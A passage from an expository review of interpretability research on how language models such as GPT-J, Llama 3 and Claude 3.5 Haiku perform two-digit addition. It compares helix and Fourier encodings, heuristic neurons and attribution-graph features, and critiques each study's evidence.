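*B*(*a*) consists of nine quantities: the number *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* turns these into a vector with as many dimensions as the residual stream. With a single period, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring, which goes round a circle while moving along a straight line. The generalized helix goes round four circles at different speeds while moving along one line.

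Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. The wave with period 2 vanished from the Fourier analysis when they included one more number, but they kept it because later interventions showed that it mattered. From the many slow waves, they picked the one with period 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base ten.

The formula fixes the nine quantities for every number, so fitting the helix only requires finding *C*. At each layer, the residual stream was compressed to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis, the best *C* was found by linear regression, and the result was converted back to the residual stream's original dimension.

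### Adding 36 and 59 on the circles

On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum, as in the Clock algorithm.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of 95 | What it fixes about the answer | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd | 180° |
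| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It ends in 0 or 5 | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 | 3.6° |

As in the small networks, the slowest circle could identify the answer alone, but only by a slim margin. The faster circles keep neighbouring numbers well apart, but they represent 85, 95 and 105 identically. The period-10 circle adds no information to the period-2 and period-5 circles, since an odd number that ends in 0 or 5, for example, must end in 5. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* likens this encoding to a residue number system, which stores a number as its remainders after division by several divisors. Such systems normally use divisors that share no factors, so that no remainder is redundant.

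Addition on these circles needs no carry. In 36 + 59, the units digits sum to more than ten, but the period-100 circle already represents both numbers in full, so addition on it doesn't depend on the period-10 circle.

The sums in the test go up to 198, but 95 and 195 fall at the same point on each of the four circles. The straight line could separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also noticed that many late neurons raise and lower the scores of possible answers with a period of 200, which they suggest may separate answers below 100 from those above.

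### Patching in the fitted helix

The helix could fit GPT-J's states well without capturing what the model uses. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the vector the formula gives for 36, instead of the real state, and measured how much the logit for the correct answer rose.

They compared the helix with four alternatives: the full real state, its first nine principal components, and two other fits, one with the circles but no line and one with powers of *a* up to the ninth. They ran the same comparison on five more tasks. The table gives the rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer.

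| Task | Full state | Helix | Nine principal components | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| *a* mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| *x* − *a* = 0, solve for *x* | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

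For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full state, and the principal components recover 74%. This is impressive because the principal components keep part of the real state, while the helix replaces all of it with a formula. For subtraction, the helix recovers 95%.

The principal components do better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. The equation shows most clearly that the helix leaves out something about the number that GPT-J uses. To solve *x* − 36 = 0, GPT-J only has to repeat 36, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the encoding may have additional structure.

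The name "helix" also overstates the straight line's role in addition. The circles alone score 6.83, and the line adds only 0.38. The line and the sine wave of period 100 point in similar directions in the residual stream, so the circles may already carry some of the information about size.

Several controls make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the remaining 20%. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state. They also fitted a period-100 helix without any number ending in 3, and 93 still landed between 89 and 95. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles beat the other fits in most comparisons.

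### From two helices to an answer

By the time GPT-J reaches the "=" sign, it should also have encoded the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for *a*+*b* fits the state there very well. At some layers, the helix's nine terms recover more of the effect than 27 principal components do.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* compares two kinds of patching to find which components produce this encoding. Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the logits, including its effect through later components. Path patching measures only the direct effect. If a component has a large total effect but a small direct one, later components must be using its output.

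GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and restoring just 20 of them has 84% of the effect of restoring them all. Eleven of the 20, nearly all in layers 9 to 14, copy the encodings of 36 and 59 to the "=" position. Five others, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the encoding of 95 and raise the logit for "95" directly. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, output the encodings of all three numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call these mixed heads, and they are the only heads that might help compute the sum. To check these roles, the researchers replaced each head's output with only the helices that correspond to its role. This preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' combined effect.

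The MLPs matter more than the heads. The 11 MLPs in layers 14 to 27, excluding 15, 24 and 25, recover 95% of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLPs' outputs fit the helix for *a*+*b* increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and the direct effect on the logits grows. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore divide the MLPs into a group that builds the encoding of the answer and a later group that reads it out.

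They then looked at individual neurons. Keeping 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and setting all others to their average still let GPT-J complete 80% of the prompts. For each of these neurons, they fitted a formula to its input before the nonlinear function:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\ b,\ a+b\}} \left( c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t}) \right)$$

Here *T* runs over the four periods, and the *c*'s and *d*'s are fitted separately for each neuron. The formula models a neuron's input as a sum of linear and periodic terms in *a*, *b* and *a*+*b*. The *a* and *b* terms dominate in the earlier MLPs, then the *a*+*b* terms from about layer 19. This is consistent with the earlier MLPs building the *a*+*b* helix and the later ones reading it out.

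When the fitted inputs replaced the real ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance, answering roughly 60% of prompts correctly. A similar replacement did not reduce the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' small network, so the helix account is much less complete than theirs, even for the neurons it covers.

### The missing step

One step is missing from this evidence: Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how MLPs 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. If 36 has the angle *A* and 59 the angle *B* on some circle, the Clock algorithm needs products such as cos *A* cos *B*. A nonlinear neuron could supply one, since the square of *u*+*v*, for example, contains the product 2*uv*. But such a product yields two waves:

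$$\cos A\cos B = \tfrac12\left[\cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)\right]$$

Only the first belongs to the encoding of 95, so other neurons would have to cancel the second. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) count the helix study among those that describe the geometry of numbers without showing how a model computes with it. They then identified a small group of neurons in Llama 3.1-8B that compute sums on such circles.

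Kantamneni and Tegmark regard computing the helix for *a*+*b* as the crux of the Clock algorithm, so they take its presence as compelling evidence that all three models use the algorithm. This inference goes too far, because other methods of addition could produce the same helix. For example, a model could memorise all 10,000 sums and store each answer as a helix because its later layers use numbers in that form. Given 36+59, it would look up the vector for 95. Its MLP outputs would fit the helix for *a*+*b*, and patching in that helix would raise the logit for 95, just as in GPT-J. A model that added the digits in columns and then converted the result into a helix would pass the same tests.

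The neuron fits are limited evidence about which algorithm the model uses. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream, so if the stream contains helices for 36 and 59, almost any neuron that reads them will have waves of the same periods in its input, whatever it does next. The small networks in the previous section illustrate the problem, since the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that both begin and end with circles.

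Kantamneni and Tegmark always inserted the fit for a single number. A sharper test would mix two numbers, keeping 36 on the line and three of the circles but putting 37 on the period-10 circle. If GPT-J adds each circle separately, the answer's position on the period-10 circle should move from 5 to 6, and its positions on the other circles should not change. This test still would not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because the Pizza also treats each circle separately.

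The right encoding also doesn't guarantee a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes models that learned clearer encodings of the remainders of the numbers they were adding, but whose accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than they had trained on.

Kantamneni and Tegmark doubt that the Clock fully explains how language models add. Even one-layer transformers can solve addition in more than one way, and models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Models such as Gemma 2 also have to combine separate digits. Llama is a more specific reason for doubt, because its helix for *a*+*b* at the "=" sign has less causal effect than in GPT-J or Pythia, even though its encodings of the two inputs fit the helix well. Other researchers had also found neurons in Llama 3 that respond to sums in patterns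 unlike those in GPT-J. In a post about their work, Kantamneni and Tegmark write that language models probably combine several algorithms.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* suggests that Llama may differ because its MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. But the Clock requires multiplication, which is hard to do with a simple MLP, so one might expect a gated MLP to suit the Clock better.

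### Other descriptions of the same numbers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found waves with similar periods in a language model. They fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. They then split each layer's contribution to the logits into waves. The slow waves raised the logits of numbers close to the right answer. The fast waves, with periods of about ten or less, raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by the wave's period. For 36+59, slow waves would raise the logits of numbers near 95, and a fast wave of period 10 would raise those of 75, 85, 95 and 105.

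They tested this by filtering waves out of the layers' outputs:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% correct | 35.9% correct | 5.9% correct |
| Fast | 78.4% correct | 98.1% correct | 27.1% correct |

The model's mistakes also fit the helix account. Without low-frequency waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high-frequency waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

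Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly works out its remainders. This agrees with the helix account on how numbers are encoded, but in the helix account attention mostly moves numbers around and the MLPs add them. The two studies used different models and different measurements. An attention head that copies a remainder computed elsewhere would also add a fast wave to the logits, so the filters do not show where the model computed the remainder.

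In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) proposed that models encode each decimal digit on its own circle. They noticed that wrong answers from Llama 3 8B often differ from the right one in a single digit, and not always the last. They trained a probe for each digit and recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other number bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy.

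This differs from the helix in how it represents the tens. On a digit circle, 36 sits at the position for 3 and 59 at the position for 5. Adding their angles gives the position for 8, so the model needs a carry from the units to reach 9. The period-100 circle needs no carry because the position on it shifts slightly with every number. But the probes cannot easily distinguish these two arrangements. On a perfect period-100 circle, 30 to 39 occupy one tenth of the circumference, so a probe could read off the tens digit by checking which tenth a number falls in, as long as the signal near the boundaries was very clean.

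Levy and Geva also intervened on Llama by giving it prompts of the form "375+0=" and reversing its position on one digit's circle, which should change that digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The exact-match rate is far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but most of the behaviour remains unexplained. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the models may have other, redundant encodings of the same number.

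Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, argued that a single direction tracks a number's value. They studied Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on sums of numbers with two to ten digits. Their probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, and the predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of the number itself. When they shifted Mistral's internal state along this direction, the model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. This is good evidence that the direction affects the size of the answer, but weak evidence about exact addition, because any larger number counted as a success.

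Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line would be precise enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's encodings of 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (*R*² = 0.997). They then added numbers by adding their positions on the line and choosing the nearest answer. This method was right on less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J was right on more than 80%. Even a tiny deviation from the line can turn an answer of 95 into 94.

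The line may not be evenly spaced either. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the gaps between successive numbers shrink as the numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), logarithmic size accounts for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between encodings, and the number of digits for only 8% to 15%. These results describe the overall shape of the encodings, and the features that vary most are not necessarily the ones that matter for a task. In the patching experiments on addition, for example, the nine directions of greatest variation did worse than the helix.

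Some of the disagreement is only about wording. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes both size and parity as straight directions. A straight direction for parity is compatible with the helix's period-2 circle, because that circle has only two occupied points, one for even numbers and one for odd, and two points always lie on a line.

Where the descriptions really differ, they may apply to different operations. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number seen so far in a sequence. Its number encodings formed a curve stretched along one main direction. When they changed a number's position along that direction, the model often compared it differently with other numbers but almost never mistook it for another number. When they changed everything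 else instead, the model reported the substituted number in 92% of cases, and its comparisons hardly changed. A result from a model this small shows only that such a division is possible. Still, it would make sense for a language model to compare 36 with 59 mainly by their positions on a line and to use the circles to compute the exact sum.

### Later tests of the helix

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues later found wave-like number encodings in eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families (*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, 2025). The number embeddings of all eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. In six models, probes built from sine waves also recovered numbers from ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, usually with more than 90% accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only arithmetic prompts, and probes trained only on such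 prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates from this pattern. Gemma 2 2B also seems to depart from it by building up its encoding more gradually. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's encoding of numbers in three-digit sums becomes more geometric over successive layers.

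A model also needs more than these circles to add correctly. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama 3.1-8B to bring its number circles closer to perfect ones, without training it on correct answers. Its accuracy on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Most of the benefit must have come from changes that the training caused elsewhere in the model's state.

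*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct re-examination, covering two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. Kumar and colleagues compared how well several shapes describe the way the models encode quantities such as the operands, the carry and the digits of the answer at the "=" position. A plain helix came first in only 2 of 1,457 comparisons, while a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the number, came first in 1,208 and a torus in 230. They regard this as a refinement of the helix account, which is fair, especially as their plain helix had just one period and Kantamneni and Tegmark's had four.

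Another finding by Kumar and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim that an encoding of the answer reveals the algorithm. When they removed related quantities, such as the operands' digits, from the models' states, the shapes stood out less clearly in 81% of cases. This was true in every case for the shapes of the answer's digits and the carry. A circle that seems to encode the final 5 of 95 may therefore come from the encodings of quantities that determine that digit.

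To measure how much the models rely on these shapes, they also removed the directions that a shape occupies. This lowered accuracy on addition by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. The evidence for the helix account is therefore weakest in Llama, the best of the three at adding.

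## Heuristic neurons in Llama 3 and lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) appeared before the helix study and gives a quite different account of addition in Llama 3. In its account, the model adds using a few thousand neurons rather than a single procedure. Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. The paper calls this collection a "bag of heuristics". In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the answer to 36+59 also results from several partial rules. The study maps how these rules feed into one another.

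### The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models bare problems such as "226−68=", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations, and searched for the circuit using only problems that the model solved. To find the components that matter, they patched one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

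$$E(r,r') = \frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Here *r* is the correct answer, *r′* is the answer to the other problem, and *P* and *P*\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If the problem is 36+59 and the patch comes from 21+17, a component scores high when the patch makes 38 more likely or 95 less likely.

Few attention heads scored high, and six are enough for addition. Three heads are used in all four operations. One copies the first number to the "=" position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. The first MLP adds information about each number separately. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. From layer 16 on, the MLPs at the "=" position do most of the computation, and a probe can read the answer there with high accuracy. So far this agrees with Kantamneni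 and Tegmark's description of GPT-J, in which attention moves the numbers and the MLPs add them.

To test whether the circuit was complete, Nikankin and colleagues replaced every component outside it with that component's average output, and then computed the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

*NL* is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. *M* is the intact model, for which *NL* is 1 on every problem it solves, and ∅ is the model with all components averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Llama 3 8B's circuit scored 0.96 on average, with 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.96 for division and 0.90 for multiplication, which needed 20 heads.

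Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but that figure is based on how close the correct answer's logit is to the highest logit, not on how often the circuit answers correctly. If the circuit alone were given 36+59 and assigned "94" a logit of 20 and "95" a logit of 19, *NL* would be 0.95 even though the answer would be wrong.

They then patched the neurons in the later MLPs one at a time. Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, still gave high faithfulness. Each operation has its own set of 3,200 important neurons across 16 layers, and any two sets overlap by 54% on average.

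### Sorting neurons into rules

An MLP neuron can act as a rule, with its input weights as the condition and its output vector as the consequence. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226−68, these include the correct answer, 158, and about thirty other numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. In an indirect heuristic, the condition depends on only one of the two numbers being added or subtracted, and the output vector often carries information for later layers without promoting any sensible answer.

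By looking at many activation patterns, they arrived at five types of rule. The examples in the table are conditions that 36+59 would meet.

| Type | Condition | Example for 36+59 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | The result is between 90 and 100 |
| Modulo | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 5 |
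| Pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | The result ends in 5 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | None |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | None |

A program then matched neurons to rules. It recorded each neuron's activation on every pair of numbers. For direct heuristics, it multiplied each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the correct answer. If *k* problems satisfy a rule, the program took the *k* problems with the highest values and matched the neuron to the rule if at least 60% of them satisfied it. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons implement at least one heuristic.

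The 91% figure is weaker evidence for broad rules than for narrow ones. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that responded at random would score about 50% on that rule. Only about one problem in ten has a result ending in 5, so a score of 60% on that rule is far above chance. Nikankin and colleagues had no independently labelled neurons to check the program against, and they chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand. They also acknowledge that the types reflect patterns people recognise. The remaining 9% of neurons might follow rules nobody has thought of.

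### Removing the rules

If these rules produce the answers, removing one should lower accuracy mainly on the problems it applies to. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set all its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that met the heuristic's condition and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by 29 percentage points from an average of 95%, and it fell less on the others.

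The model therefore still solved most problems that matched a rule after that rule's neurons were removed. One reason is that other rules still supported the same answer. If the neurons for results ending in 5 are removed, those for odd results and for results near 95 remain. Another reason is that many neurons don't activate on some of the problems their rule should cover.

In a second experiment, the researchers took a single problem, listed the rules that its numbers and correct result satisfy, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons matched to rules that did not apply. This experiment is stronger evidence than the first because the researchers could use the labels to predict which neurons a particular problem needs. It does not show that the labels fully describe those neurons, since rough labels could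 lead to the same prediction.

The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against their first hypothesis, that the model lacked enough rules for the harder problems. They then added up how much the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer. This total was slightly higher for the solved problems, and they conclude that the model fails mainly because its rules promote the correct answer too weakly. But the total doesn't include how much the neurons promote wrong answers. The model answers 85 to 36+59 when 85 gets a higher logit than 95, so explaining the mistake requires measuring the support for both numbers.

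They also asked whether the heuristics replaced an earlier method during training. For this they used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training, and examined those from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well, to the final step, 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each intermediate stage, the ones that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the model had no other method that worked without them.

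This rules out a competing method only after training step 23,000. Pythia is also a weak example of arithmetic ability, since the finished model solved 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions in these tests. The ablations covered only problems it could solve.

### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether Llama uses the same neurons when a calculation appears in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. This matters because most sums that people give a language model are not written like "36+59=". The format can also affect accuracy greatly. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of the same set of multiplications in symbols, 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code.

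They located the important neurons separately for each format in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the ranking. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to bring the late MLPs close to full faithfulness in all three formats. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

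Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

They infer that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. But in the successful run on 36+59, these late neurons already push the output towards 95, so copying them largely means copying the answer. The transfer therefore shows only that the model can read an answer from the same neurons in every format, not that it computes the answer in the same way. It also doesn't explain why the neurons were in the wrong state to begin with.

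For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial agreement was higher, and well above chance. Many neurons thus keep part of their role when the format changes, but calling the rules themselves "form-invariant" overstates the result.

### Between an algorithm and memory

Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between memorisation and a "robust algorithm" such as column addition. They reject memorisation of individual answers because each rule covers many problems. A rule for results between 150 and 180, for example, would cover more than 4,000 of the subtractions they could pose. They reject a robust algorithm because they find many independent rules in no particular order, and because the model makes mistakes that a sound algorithm would not. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of additions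 and 84% of multiplications.

The case against memorisation is sound, at least for wholesale storage of question-and-answer pairs, but distinguishing heuristics from an algorithm is much harder. Imperfect accuracy doesn't distinguish them, because a child who occasionally forgets a carry is still doing column addition. The independence of the rules doesn't either, because separate rules can combine to give an exact answer. For example, "the result is odd", "the result is divisible by 5" and "the result is between 90 and 99" together leave only 95. A complete set of such rules, applied in any order, would solve every sum in its range. McCracken and colleagues found much the same arrangement in small networks for modular addition, where each neuron promotes some of the possible answers and the contributions add up, and they called it an algorithm.

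A better criterion may be how briefly one can describe the rules. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes that an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. If 3,200 neurons follow from one short scheme, such as "estimate the size, find the remainders, combine", the scheme is an algorithm and the neurons are its parts. "Bag of heuristics" is the better name if the only accurate description is a list of 3,200 conditions with their exceptions. By this criterion the difference is a matter of degree, since the five types of rule shorten the description, while neurons that miss some of the problems their rule covers lengthen it.

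*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers some early support for a shorter description. In a small exploratory analysis, neurons in a circuit for one digit position had patterns like those of the heuristics. For example, one neuron in the units-digit circuit responds to even results. The heuristics might therefore be pieces of a digit-by-digit procedure. Both kinds of computation could also coexist, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out for exact and heuristic methods in general.

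Calling these neurons "heuristic" also leaves part of the addition unexplained. When Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared addition neurons, most of the labels were for rules about the sum: 808 for its digits, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range. Rules about the digits or range of just one of the numbers being added accounted for 222 and 167. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule only if some part of the model has already worked out that 36+59 ends in 5. The labels describe when the neuron is active, but not how the model works out that last digit.

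### Replacing neurons with features

Anthropic's researchers traced this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Many of the model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features as its basic unit instead. A feature is an artificial neuron that is usually inactive and often has a recognisable meaning.

The features come from a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate Claude's MLPs. At each layer ℓ it reads the residual stream *x* and computes feature activations *a*. It then estimates the MLP's output *y* from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

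$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training optimizes the transcoder for accurate estimates and for using few features at a time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

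Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*, which only approximates Claude. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local version that keeps the attention patterns from Claude's own run and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes". The local version's output matches Claude's exactly, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the corrections guarantee the match.

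With attention fixed, the features influence one another in a simple way. The effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a_s* is the source's activation and *w* is the strength of the connection. These effects add up to the target's input. Drawing the features as nodes and the effects as arrows gives an attribution graph. The full graph is far too large to read, so a program removes the least influential nodes, typically nine out of ten. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' contributions in Claude itself.

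### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" that shows Claude estimating the size of the sum on one path while working out its last digit on another.

The first path uses features for approximate size, such as one for adding a number near 57. These features activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. On the second path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for exactly that combination, written "\_6 + \_9", which activates features for a sum ending in 5.

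The first path narrows the sum to numbers close to 92, and the second narrows it to numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105. Only 95 fits both. Features for a sum ending in 95 combine the two paths, and the model outputs "95". Ameisen and colleagues also draw a third path of intermediate precision. No path contains a carry, because the size estimate already takes in both numbers in full.

The "\_6 + \_9" feature works like one cell of a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues can show why such lookup features are needed. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so one that reads two numbers directly receives a contribution from each. Call its total input *f*. Then

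$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. That would make the left side high, so at least one term on the right would be high too, and the feature would wrongly be active on 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step. The model can first detect particular combinations, such as 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, and then let each of them activate the feature for 5.

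This fills the gap in the bag of heuristics for Claude's features, but the proof does not apply to Llama. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, and a product can pick out a range of values of *a*+*b* directly. For example, (*a*+*b*−89)(100−*a*−*b*) is positive only when *a*+*b* is from 90 to 99.

The interventions, which reversed the sign of one group of features at a time, largely confirmed that the two paths are separate. Reversing the features for a final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Claude confidently answered 98, keeping the 9 of 95 but changing the last digit to 8, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but Claude answered 91. Reversing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

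Ameisen and colleagues then looked at the connections between all features involved in two-digit sums. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the features for "\_6 + \_9", "\_7 + \_8" and so on, as the single graph had suggested. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers. They call the result a "graph of heuristics" because it adds the connections missing from Nikankin's "bag of heuristics". They regard the helix as a complementary description of the same kind of computation, although some important features, such as one for sums beginning with 9, cannot be described simply in terms of waves.

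*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of the sum or its tens digit, as Claude's features do, and others that track its remainder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with transcoder features at one layer of a Llama model. Setting the addition neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, and removing 87 addition features lowered it to 30.6%. Most of the features that affected accuracy corresponded to single neurons. Another group of features matched neurons less well and had no noticeable effect, which suggests that incompletely trained transcoders can contain features the model does not use.

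### Addition in tables and citations

The "\_6 + \_9" feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of costs that rise by a similar amount each month, and in a list of astronomical measurements. One measurement in the list began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45 (6 + 39).

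In one case, Claude has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the last two digits come from 36+59. The attribution graph contains five features recognisable from the plain sum, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

To test whether the lookup feature affects the prediction, the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9. Since 9+9 ends in 8, the year should change from 1995 to 1998, and it did. This is better evidence than merely suppressing the feature, because the researchers could predict the specific wrong answer in advance. The result also makes it unlikely that the feature only recognises the format of arithmetic exercises. But the evidence comes from one citation, and the swap tests only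 the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it chooses the numbers to add. They also found a sum used as an intermediate step in the expression (4+5)×3.

### Claude's explanation of its own method

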